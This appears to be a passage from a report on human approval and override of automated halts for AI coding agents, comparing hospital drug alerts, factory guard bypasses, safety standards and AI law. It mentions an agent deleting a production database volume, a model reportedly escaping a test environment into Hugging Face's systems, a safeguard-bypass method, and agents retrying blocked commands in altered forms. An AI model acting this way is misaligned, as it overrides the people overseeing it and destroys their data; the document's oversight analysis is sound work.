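Many approval prompts show a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found this problem in 31 of the 290 reports it covers. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

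An action that looks harmless can also complete a forbidden sequence of actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the agent's request reveals the violation.

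Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny twelve requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt. One kind contained the same facts as the full log, but it also gave the combined effect in a single statement (for example, that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows) and linked that statement to the evidence.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved (*h*) | Harmless requests approved (*b*) | Median time | Workload score |
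|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the plainest and the fullest prompt, while harmless approvals fell by about six percentage points. The ratio *b/h*, which determines when an override stops being worthwhile, rose from 1.7 to 3.5. If we ignore the burden of review, an override with the fullest prompt therefore remains better than a non-overridable halt up to an *L/D* about twice as high as with the plainest prompt.

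The fullest prompt took 17 seconds longer. That would add about 14 minutes for the 48 halts that auto mode would produce in 10,000 commands, but 47 hours if people had to approve all 10,000. Selective halts may help mainly by making a thorough prompt practical, since a person who receives few prompts can spend half a minute on each.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect reduced unsafe approvals by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but this gain is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Each prompt had only 20 users, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than a developer would normally see, so people had good reason to stay alert. The statements in the experiment were also correct. In a separate test, the monitor that would have to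 produce these statements detected 89.2% of violations, and a person who relies on them will probably approve most of the violations it misses.

In the database case, a better halt message might show that the volume serves production, that the user asked for a fix in staging, and that the last booking arrived four minutes ago. A developer whose agent had confused staging with production would see the mistake at once. If the volume were obsolete, the message would show that no booking had arrived for a week, and the developer could release the halt with more confidence.

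### Adding friction

Designers can also try to make people think before they decide, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. For example, the software may ask for the person's own answer before it shows the machine's, or make them wait for the machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Cognitive forcing reduced people's tendency to accept wrong AI advice more than simply showing them an explanation did. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced this tendency most.

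A halt could use the same idea by requiring the developer to name the volume they expect to delete before it shows the name in the agent's command. If the two names differ, the developer has found the mistake. Naming the volume is harder to do without thinking than pressing a key, and ordinary software can check a name more easily than a typed reason. This check would not catch the mistake if the developer is wrong about what the volume contains.

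Interrupting people does not always annoy them. Among Li and colleagues' participants who noticed no attack, those with the interrupting dialog rated the session as more pleasant than those with the single notice (4.59 against 4.12). But each person did only three tasks, so the dialog had little chance to become annoying. Worryingly, people who saw the warnings and still missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterward. One said the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety".

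Requiring a reason also adds friction, but a person can make up their mind first and type the reason afterward. None of the four 2026 experiments on agents required a reason. The best evidence on this requirement still comes from the hospital trials, whose results were mixed, so the worked example's values for a justified override remain guesses.

Warning developers about the risks is unlikely to replace any of these measures. In a survey of 201 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Those who did were more likely to report approving actions without close review, even after adjusting for how much they used agents (odds ratio 2.76, 95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). These are self-reports, and knowing about incidents probably does not make developers careless, but it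 clearly did not stop them from approving actions without close review.

A company can measure *h* for its own developers rather than rely on other people's values. It can plant dangerous-looking commands that cannot run, as Anthropic did, and count how many the developers release. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI companies, the share of planted flaws that neither AI monitors nor people catch. Planted commands would also raise the share of halts that are correct. If developers match their responses to that share, as most of the students did with alarms, they should become more careful with real commands too.

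## Records of overrides and workarounds in daily use

Logs from daily use record how often people overrode halts and what reasons they entered. Unlike experiments with planted dangers, these logs rarely show which halts were correct, so someone has to judge afterwards which overrides were right. Researchers have done this with hospital prescribing software since about 2000. Records from coding agents are much newer, and most of the published figures come from Anthropic.

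### Override rates in hospitals

Clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts in the older research, and later figures are similar. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%.

Clinicians override nearly all the alerts from some systems. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who accepted fewer than 1% of warnings about drug interactions and allergies. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians at two hospitals in Riyadh overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts between June 2015 and December 2017.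 About 80% of those alerts warned of a duplicate drug. A doctor could trigger several of them by combining warfarin tablets of different strengths to make up nine milligrams. For inpatients, the software produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) reports that clinicians at 36 primary care practices in Boston accepted 40% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts over three years. The hospital group had already removed many unimportant warnings and sorted the rest into three levels. For life-threatening combinations, the clinician had to stop one of the drugs. For serious ones, the clinician could override the alert after choosing a reason from a menu. The mildest warnings did not interrupt the clinician. All the overrides in the study were of alerts at the middle level.

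### Bad alerts, bad decisions or both

In the notation of the cost formula, the override rate is *qh + (1 − q)b*, so different situations can produce the same rate. Suppose that 5% of alerts are correct. A careful clinician who releases every harmless order and no harmful one overrides 95% of alerts. So does a clinician who clicks without reading and happens to release 95% of both harmful and harmless orders. The hospital should fix the alerts in both cases, but in the second it also has to worry about the clinician's decisions. The two problems can occur together because frequent false alarms give people a reason to stop reading.

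Reviewers tell these cases apart by checking the patient's record. In Riyadh, two pharmacists examined 307 overridden alerts and judged whether the software had followed its own rule in showing each alert and whether the override was right for the patient. Their answers point to different problems for different types of alert.

| Alert type in Riyadh | Share overridden | Alert followed its rule | Override was appropriate | Likely problem |
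|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg allergy | 64.2% | 100% | 95.0% | The rule is too broad |
| Dose range | 97.8% | 61.1% | 88.9% | The software often misapplies its rule |
| New drug allergy | 49.3% | 86.5% | 43.2% | Clinicians dismiss valid warnings |

Clinicians overrode alerts for new drug allergies much less often than most other alerts, yet more than half of those overrides were wrong. A hospital that looked only for high override rates would have missed the most worrying decisions. Each row is based on only 36 to 40 reviewed alerts, so the percentages are rough.

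The pharmacists judged 79% of the 307 overrides appropriate. They reviewed similar numbers of most alert types, although duplicate-drug alerts were far more common. Weighting each type by its actual number of overrides raises the appropriate share to about 87%.

In Boston, a physician and a pharmacist screened 496 overrides against lists of dangerous combinations, then judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The overrides came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, eight from each, so the result may not apply to other clinicians. More than half of the 62 had wrongly overridden at least three of their eight alerts.

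Studies also define "appropriate" differently. Poly and colleagues report shares of appropriate overrides ranging from 29.4% to 100%. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but each research team wrote its own criteria. Poly and colleagues list another study from the same three years as the Boston one, with the same override rate for interaction alerts (about 60%), but its reviewers judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate. The Boston study's share of appropriate overrides would fall from 68% to 43% if an override counted as appropriate only when the clinician also took the promised precaution.

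Even a perfect review of overrides is not enough to calculate *h* or *b*, because it leaves out the alerts that people accepted. If the Boston result held for all overrides, clinicians wrongly released about 19% of all flagged orders. *h* could then be anywhere from about 33%, if every order they gave up was dangerous, to 100%, if none was. A company that reviews its developers' overrides should therefore also review a sample of the halts they left in place.

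Few studies check whether anyone was harmed. Only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at injuries from drugs, and the review lists an increase in such injuries due to inappropriate overrides in all five.

### What people enter as a reason

The Riyadh software prompted clinicians for a reason each time, so it nominally used a justified override. But its menu let them give no reason, which they did for 37.7% of overrides. For another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. About 81% of the entries therefore explain nothing. Clinicians typed their own text in 0.3% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh".

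The Boston menu offered more specific reasons, and clinicians chose "will monitor as recommended" for 44% of the reviewed overrides. This reason records what the clinician intended to do. Slight and colleagues found that clinicians had completed the monitoring in only 43 (35.5%) of 121 appropriate overrides with this reason, so anyone who took the logged reasons at face value would have overestimated how many patients were monitored.

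An empty explanation field can also be misleading. Clinicians chose "other" without giving an explanation for 80 of the 496 overrides, but the reviewers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of those 80. Many of these clinicians probably had a reason and saw no point in typing it.

Some systems require only a click to proceed. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, one prescriber described a message that required a yes or no answer on whether the prescription complied with state law. Another said that prescribers are "so trained to click through things" that important messages get lost. A third had learned the legal limit from the software's default of three days, although the law allowed five. A halt message should therefore state whether it enforces a law, a company policy or just a default setting.

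Reasons for an override are more useful when software can check them. A clinician who promises to monitor a patient could receive a reminder if no test result arrives. If a developer enters "I have a backup" when deleting a volume, the system can check for the backup before it runs the command. A free-text note that customers have moved is harder to check, but the system could at least display the date of the last booking beside it.

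### Overload or habituation

People often blame high override rates on "alert fatigue", a term that covers two mechanisms. Ancker and colleagues separate overload, in which people receive too many uninformative alerts to sort through, from habituation, in which people respond less to an alert simply because they have seen it for a long time. A designer would reduce overload by removing alerts, and habituation by changing how an alert looks or retiring it after a while.

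To test for overload, the study analysed about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. The volume and repetition of alerts therefore seem to matter more than how busy a clinician is.

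Ancker and colleagues tested for habituation by following six newly launched reminders and found no decline in acceptance over time. Six reminders is a small sample, and in an earlier study they cite, the response rate to alerts that recruited patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The effect of the nearly hard stop in Pennsylvania also declined after three months.

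Low acceptance of repeated alerts is not necessarily a sign of fatigue, because a clinician who rejected a warning for good reasons should reject it again next month. The study also compared different clinicians, whose patients may differ in ways that affect both the number of reminders and the response. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit a simple overload explanation.

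Coding agents can trigger several halts within minutes by retrying a blocked command in slightly different forms. A system could group these attempts into one approval request for the developer. The request would have to show every version, or a developer who meant to approve a harmless command might also allow a dangerous one.

The timing of an alert matters as well. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, watched 18 clinicians at a London hospital. Prescribers overrode 80% of alerts during ward rounds and 51% at other times. (Their abstract gives an overall rate of 69%, but their table shows 77 of 119 alerts, or 65%.)

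The difference was largest for a reminder to assess the patient's risk of blood clots. Prescribers overrode it 14 out of 15 times on ward rounds, but 6 out of 19 times elsewhere. On rounds, a senior doctor usually decides what to prescribe and a junior enters the order, often with no time for an assessment before the team moves on. The senior doctor may never see the alert, and the log records the junior's name. Similarly, if a manager orders an urgent migration and a junior developer has to respond to the halt, the log could name the developer and not the manager.

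The reminder appeared with every drug until someone completed the assessment or chose to override it with a reason. One doctor described prescribing many drugs at once and forgetting to select the override for potassium, so the patient's potassium was not prescribed until somebody asked about it. As in the Pennsylvania trial, a halt that people could override still blocked a needed treatment because nobody noticed the halt.

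### Approvals and allow rules in Claude Code

The 97% approval rate for prompts in Anthropic's data is as ambiguous as a hospital's override rate. It may reflect harmless commands, careless users or both. The 39% rejection rate for plans is not enough to tell which.

Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which permits nearly as much. It does not say clearly whether these are shares of all users, in which case almost half had in effect removed the prompts for shell commands, or only of users with a rule, in which case about a quarter of all users had. Anthropic says the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

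At some point, 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see, so it leaves out these users while their prompts are off. If the least patient users are the first to turn prompts off, the remaining users may look more careful than users as a whole.

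Blocks by the classifier are just as hard to interpret from their frequency alone. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but a classifier that stopped only harmless commands could produce the same figure. Gusto would have to review a sample of blocks to find out whether the commands were harmful.

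### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm in sessions with manual approval and sessions in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

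Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested. These figures provide evidence from real work, which the experiment with 1,053 testers could not, but they do not show that auto mode caused the difference.

One reason is that users chose their own mode. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. If users followed that advice, more of the sessions that could damage a production database would have been manual. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, since people who turn prompts off may take more risks.

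Comparing only flagged sessions can also make two equally safe modes look different. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which contain serious harm, and the pipeline flags all six. If it also flags 94 harmless manual sessions and 244 harmless auto-mode sessions, serious harm appears in 6% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish how many sessions ran in each mode and how many of them it flagged.

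The grading adds some uncertainty too. Anthropic does not report how often its model agreed with human graders, and human graders may disagree with each other about whether a user "explicitly" asked for something. It also reports no results for sessions that skipped permission checks, although these were common and may well have been the most dangerous.

Anthropic could get closer to a causal answer by assigning the default mode at random and counting serious harm across all sessions. A weaker alternative is to use the staggered launch, in which auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026 but stayed optional for enterprise customers for a while. If harm then fell more on individual and team plans than among enterprise customers, that would be better evidence than the comparison of flagged sessions.

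### Defeated guards on machines

Turning off a coding agent's prompts has a close parallel in factories, where workers bridge or remove the devices that stop a machine when someone opens a guard. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) surveyed about 1,000 safety experts for Germany's accident insurers and collected details of about 200 cases in metalworking plants.

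The best-known result, that 37% of protective devices are bypassed temporarily or permanently, is an estimate rather than a count of devices. *Machine safety* (2012), in the safety-standards newsletter KANBrief, says the study "has shown" it. The full German text, available from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), gives just under 37% as the estimate of 940 respondents. Safety specialists employed by the companies put the share at just under a third.

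DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* describes a newer survey of 839 people, which ran from 2020 to 2022. Participants estimated that workers had defeated the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and for particular tasks on the other 17.2%. In wood and metal companies, the estimate was 39.6%. These figures cannot show a trend since 2006, because the earlier survey asked about devices and the later one about machines. The later survey also recruited people through trade fairs, seminars and social media, which may have attracted those with an interest in the problem. Still, both surveys suggest that people routinely bypass safeguards, even where they could lose a hand.

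### Why people bypass a halt instead of releasing it

The halt often makes a legitimate task impossible. In the newer German survey, 63.3% of participants named troubleshooting as a task for which workers most often defeat safeguards, followed by set-up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). A mechanic may need to watch a part move to adjust it, but opening the guard stops the machine. KANBrief explains that many machines, including new ones, lack a safe mode for this work. British research summarised in *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* also attributes the problem to poor design and reports that operators often considered the guards impractical.

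About 45% of participants said that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, but only 15% said so of devices such as light curtains, which get in the way less. For agents, the equivalent of a safe set-up mode might be a migration mode that allows changes to one named database for an hour while still blocking deletions elsewhere. Without such a mode, a developer with a legitimate migration may turn off every check.

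Repeated halts also make a bypass attractive, because it only has to be set up once, whereas each halt needs its own override. If releasing a halt takes 20 seconds and writing a broad allow rule takes a minute, the rule saves time from the fourth halt onwards. In the 2006 survey, 43% of the reasons respondents gave for bypassing safeguards concerned saving time, working under time pressure or raising output. Making an override slower can therefore push people towards a bypass, even if it improves the decisions of those who still use the override.

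Sometimes the check itself doesn't work. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) examines five hospitals where software prompts nurses to scan the patient's wristband and the drug before giving it. The study identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes, including smudged labels, missing wristbands, dead batteries and poor wireless connections. Some staff attached copies of patients' barcodes to carts, door frames or their own belt rings and scanned those instead. Nurses also used the system's official override, bypassing alerts for 10.3% of the drugs they recorded.

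People are more likely to bypass a halt when their superiors tolerate it. Half of the participants in the newer German survey knew of a case where a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard. Where superiors tolerated this, participants estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Participants in these workplaces also reported accidents from defeated safeguards about twice as often (36.8% against 17.9%). Tolerance may not explain the whole difference, since small companies tolerate bypassing more and may have other problems. Manufacturers sometimes set the example too, as 21.3% of participants had seen a manufacturer's own staff defeat a safeguard.

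### What a bypass takes away

A bypass can remove other people's protection as well as the user's own. DGUV considers permanently defeated safeguards especially dangerous because they endanger workers who don't know about them. A developer who adds a broad allow rule to a shared project creates the same risk for colleagues.

People may also forget to end a bypass. Herrmann gives the example of emergency brake assistants in lorries, which can brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just in front. Some drivers switch the assistant off in these situations and occasionally forget to switch it back on. He gives no figures for how often this happens. He proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time and signals when the assistant is active again. A coding agent could similarly restore its checks at the end of each task, so that the developer would have to decide again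 to keep them off.

The suspended system can also stay active in the background and record what happens. If drivers press the button at every slip road, the manufacturer learns that the assistant needs adjusting there. A bypass usually prevents this information from being recorded. The developers most annoyed by false stops may be the first to stop using the system, so the override log then contains fewer complaints and the check looks better than it is.

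Investigators also lose evidence. Apfeld and colleagues carried out their survey partly because German accident statistics had no code for defeated safeguards, so nobody could count the resulting injuries. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organisation that follows workplace risks, mentions about 10,000 injuries a year, which should be treated as a rough estimate because of the missing code.

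A false record can be worse than a missing one. When a nurse scans a barcode on a door frame, the software records that the patient was correctly identified, and an investigator may then rule out the mistake that occurred. A developer who runs an agent with a colleague's access token could leave a similarly misleading record.

Companies can detect some bypasses by comparing two logs. The database server records every deletion that reaches it, whatever program sent the command, and the check records every command it examines. A deletion that appears only in the server's log bypassed the check. This method works only if neither the agent nor the developer can edit the logs. It reveals the bypass only after the data has been deleted, so it is most useful together with an undo window.

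## What standards and law require, and who answers for an override

Factories and chemical plants have had rules for decades on how machines stop, how people restart them and when workers may switch off a safeguard. AI law is newer and deals mainly with whether a person can stop a system. It contains few rules on who may lift a halt that the system triggered itself.

The machine rules come from technical standards. These are not laws, but a machine that follows the standards on the EU's official list is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The standards were not written with AI agents in mind, so applying them to agents means starting from the reason for each rule.

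### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Stop category | What happens to the machine | A possible equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately | The system ends the agent's program and revokes its access at once |
| 1 | It brakes under control, then loses power | The system finishes or reverses the current step, then revokes the agent's access |
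| 2 | It brakes under control and keeps its power | The agent pauses but keeps its access |

Cutting the power is simple and reliable, but a heavy roller may keep turning. If its motor can brake it sooner, a category 1 stop is safer. The choice is similar for an agent halfway through a database migration. Ending its program at once could leave customers' bookings unusable, while a controlled stop could first restore the old database structure. Software outside the agent should do the restoring, since the agent's mistake may have caused the halt.

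Emergency stops must be category 0 or 1, because a machine that keeps its power could start moving again if its controls fail. Similarly, a paused agent whose passwords still work could resume because of a software fault or a stray message. A pause is enough when a check has flagged a single command. If a monitor finds signs that the agent is evading its restrictions, the system should also revoke the agent's access. Revoking access doesn't recall commands the agent has already sent, and Perez points out that a clean stop must also close any tasks the agent has scheduled.

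### Why a reset must not restart the machine

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, makes stopping a machine easier than restarting it. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which must override all other functions. To lift the stop, somebody has to reset the device that triggered it. The reset must not itself restart the machine, which takes a separate command.

Resetting an emergency stop must not in itself restart the machine. A worker may have pressed the button because the machine had caught a colleague's arm, and if the reset also restarted the machine, someone who didn't know about the colleague could injure them again. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, contains a similar rule for automated halts triggered by a safeguard such as a light curtain. It also requires the reset control to be outside the danger zone, with a good view of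 the zone.

Most overrides of an agent's halts combine the release and the restart. Suppose a check halts a deletion on Friday and the developer releases it on Monday, after a colleague has moved some bookings back to the old volume. Under the machine rule, the release would only make the deletion possible again. The system would then look up what the volume contains now, show the developer, and wait for a separate delete command. This display would also serve as the good view of the danger zone.

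Codex partly follows this pattern, because an approved action goes back to the reviewer before it runs. In Claude Code, the agent itself starts the retry once the user approves it. A separate restart takes extra time, so it is most useful when the action is hard to undo and the halt has lasted long enough for conditions to have changed.

### Removing the reason to bypass

ISO 14119 covers interlocks, the devices that stop a machine when someone opens a guard. It requires designers to consider why workers might want to defeat them. An annex offers a form where the designer notes whether a worker can do each task, such as set-up or cleaning, with the interlock in place, and what they would gain by defeating it, such as time or a better view. The designer should then remove the motive by changing the machine or adding an operating mode that suits the task. If some motive remains, the designer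 should make the interlock harder to defeat, for example by hiding the switch or using a coded key.

The standard puts the motive for defeating a guard first because making the guard harder to defeat doesn't remove the task that led workers to defeat it. The mechanics in the German surveys who defeated guards for troubleshooting still had to find the fault, and a better-hidden switch would not have helped them find it.

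A company could fill in the same form for its coding agent. If developers have to switch off every check to migrate a database, the company should create the suggested migration mode before it makes the checks harder to switch off.

Coded keys also have a software equivalent, which is an access token limited to one environment. Under ISO 14119, a key counts as highly coded if it has more than 1,000 possible variants, so a spare from another machine is unlikely to work. The PocketOS agent's token was more like a master key. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume.

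### Bypasses with a time limit

Chemical plants have automatic systems that shut down a process when a measurement such as pressure crosses a threshold. IEC 61511, the standard for these systems, allows a plant to run while part of the protection is off when necessary, for example while a technician tests a sensor. Someone must authorise this bypass, and the plant must record it and limit how long it lasts. Other measures must provide the missing protection in the meantime. An operator might watch a second gauge and shut the process down by hand if the pressure rises.

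Requiring authorisation keeps someone who is being pushed to maintain production from making the decision alone. The time limit matters because people forget to end a bypass, and the next shift learns about the bypass from the record. The substitute protection is necessary because the pressure can still rise while the sensor is off.

For an agent, an administrator could make a fresh backup, then authorise the migration mode for an hour and show the bypass to everyone working on that database. In the worked example, with a wrong release counted as ten times as bad as a false stop, switching the check off for 1,000 commands added a net loss of 4.3*D*. Ending the bypass after 50 commands would by itself reduce the added loss to about 0.2*D*.

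Attackers can also exploit a way to switch off protection. In 2017, as Perez recounts, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. An agent should therefore never hold the password for bypassing its own checks.

### What the EU AI Act lets people override

The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include certain systems used in employment, education, border control and critical infrastructure. A coding agent that maintains a car rental database is probably not one of them, so these requirements would not have covered the PocketOS incident. But they show how lawmakers have divided control between people and AI systems.

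The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For example, a recruiter must be able to invite an applicant whom the software has rejected, or stop using the software altogether.

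The EU AI Act doesn't settle whether people may override a halt. It defines an AI system's outputs to include decisions, so a company could argue that a classifier's decision to block a command is an output and that overseers must be able to override it. But Article 14 grants the power to override only "as appropriate and proportionate". The system's provider could reply that it is not appropriate to let one person release a blocked command that would shut down a power station.

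The argument for a right to override is even weaker if the halt comes from a fixed rule on a separate server, because that rule may not be part of the AI system. Perez quotes recital 73, an introductory passage of the Act, which calls for built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override. The recital does not specify whether a person may override them. A system could therefore comply whether people can override its halts freely or not at all, depending on the risk.

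The Act's closest equivalent to a second-person rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This applies to every match, so it is an approval requirement rather than an override. National or EU lawmakers can waive the requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

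The word "separately" is important. Suppose each of two reviewers approves 40% of harmful actions and 80% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, both approve 16% of the harmful actions and 64% of the harmless ones, so *b/h* doubles from 2 to 4. If the second reviewer copies the first, the ratio stays at 2. If both see the same misleading message, the ratio will probably be between 2 and 4.

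### Records, duties and dates

The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that others can identify risks and monitor how they operate. For remote biometric identification, *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the log to record at least the time of each use, the data that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified it, but it does not require their reasons.

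Article 26 of the EU AI Act also sets duties for the deployer, the company that uses a high-risk system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when people use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

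None of these duties applies yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a recent amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The law firm Reed Smith says the amendment excludes AI in products under the EU's Machinery Regulation from the high-risk rules. Those products, such as factory robots, must still meet that regulation's own requirements for emergency stops.

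### Kill switches in the United States

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems, but several bills would create one. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that they introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

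The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to stop a model from running, cut off access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use or shut the technology down. After a defined incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures. The bill has not become law. Perez notes that it went to a House subcommittee, and The Indian Express (2026) described it as stalled in September.

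Two other bills share the name AI Emergency Button Act. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one of them on 16 September 2026, and that Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced the other in the House on 24 September. In early October, ITPro said it could be months before the president signed any such bill.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 that sets up a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide. The panel must consider a kill switch for advanced systems, but the order does not require companies to build one. Two years earlier, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models.

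All these proposals concern stops that a person orders, but the Kill Switch Act is relevant to false stops because it includes a way to contest an order. As Perez describes it, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the Secretary would have to decide within five days, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. A mistaken order might leave customers without the model for most of a week. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming operation.

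A legal duty to stop a system also requires companies to have a working way to stop it. ITPro cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% of whom worked at organisations with no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time.

### Few laws cover the restart

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including laws, standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. They are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

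Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, which address much the same problem and contain no stop requirement. Counting them as one instrument would raise the proportion to seven out of 28, or a quarter. Perez left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, so the survey doesn't cover every law under which an authority could stop an AI system.

Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a running system. That Korean law allows the head of any central government agency to request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. The other binding provisions mostly concern suspending a service or ending a customer's right to use it.

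None of the forty fully specifies when operation may resume. This gap matters more than the small number of binding stops, because a legal rule on restarting would determine who may release a halt and on what evidence.

Anthropic's restart of two models in 2026 shows one way to lift a halt. The company had withdrawn them in June after an order from the US government, which had pointed to a method of bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic trained a classifier to block that method, the government validated the fix, and access returned in stages until 1 July. No statute required these steps. Perez proposes that future emergency orders should state their reasons, expire after a short period unless renewed, and specify who may certify that operation can safely resume.

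An automated halt could have a similar rule. Releasing one blocked command would require only a reason, but restarting an agent after its monitor has stopped a whole session would require someone to find the cause and confirm that they have dealt with it.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, is not binding, but its companion report on agents comes closer to a rule for restarting. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define interruptibility as people's ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. This is broader than a stop button because it includes reversal. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for undoing its effects when necessary. In the PocketOS case, that responsibility would have fallen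 at least partly on Railway, the hosting company.

Under the report's separate principle of human oversight, Bengio and colleagues describe a pattern common to several products. The agent pauses before a consequential action, gives a person structured information, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. This rules out a halt that ends automatically when a countdown expires, but it still allows a person to override the halt without recording a reason.

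### What a recorded reason proves

A log entry records which account was used to release a halt, when, and what reason was entered. It does not show that the reason was true or that the person had enough information. Many entries are also uninformative, as the hospital records showed.

An entry such as "customers moved last week" is useful to colleagues investigating a lost database even if it is false, because they learn which mistaken belief to look into. The company's lawyers may be less happy to have it, because it is proof that an automated check warned the company before the deletion, and a customer could use that warning to argue that the company was careless.

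A company will probably need to show regulators who the reviewer was, what they had the authority to decide, what triggered their intervention, where they could escalate the matter, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An organisational chart is not enough, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance.

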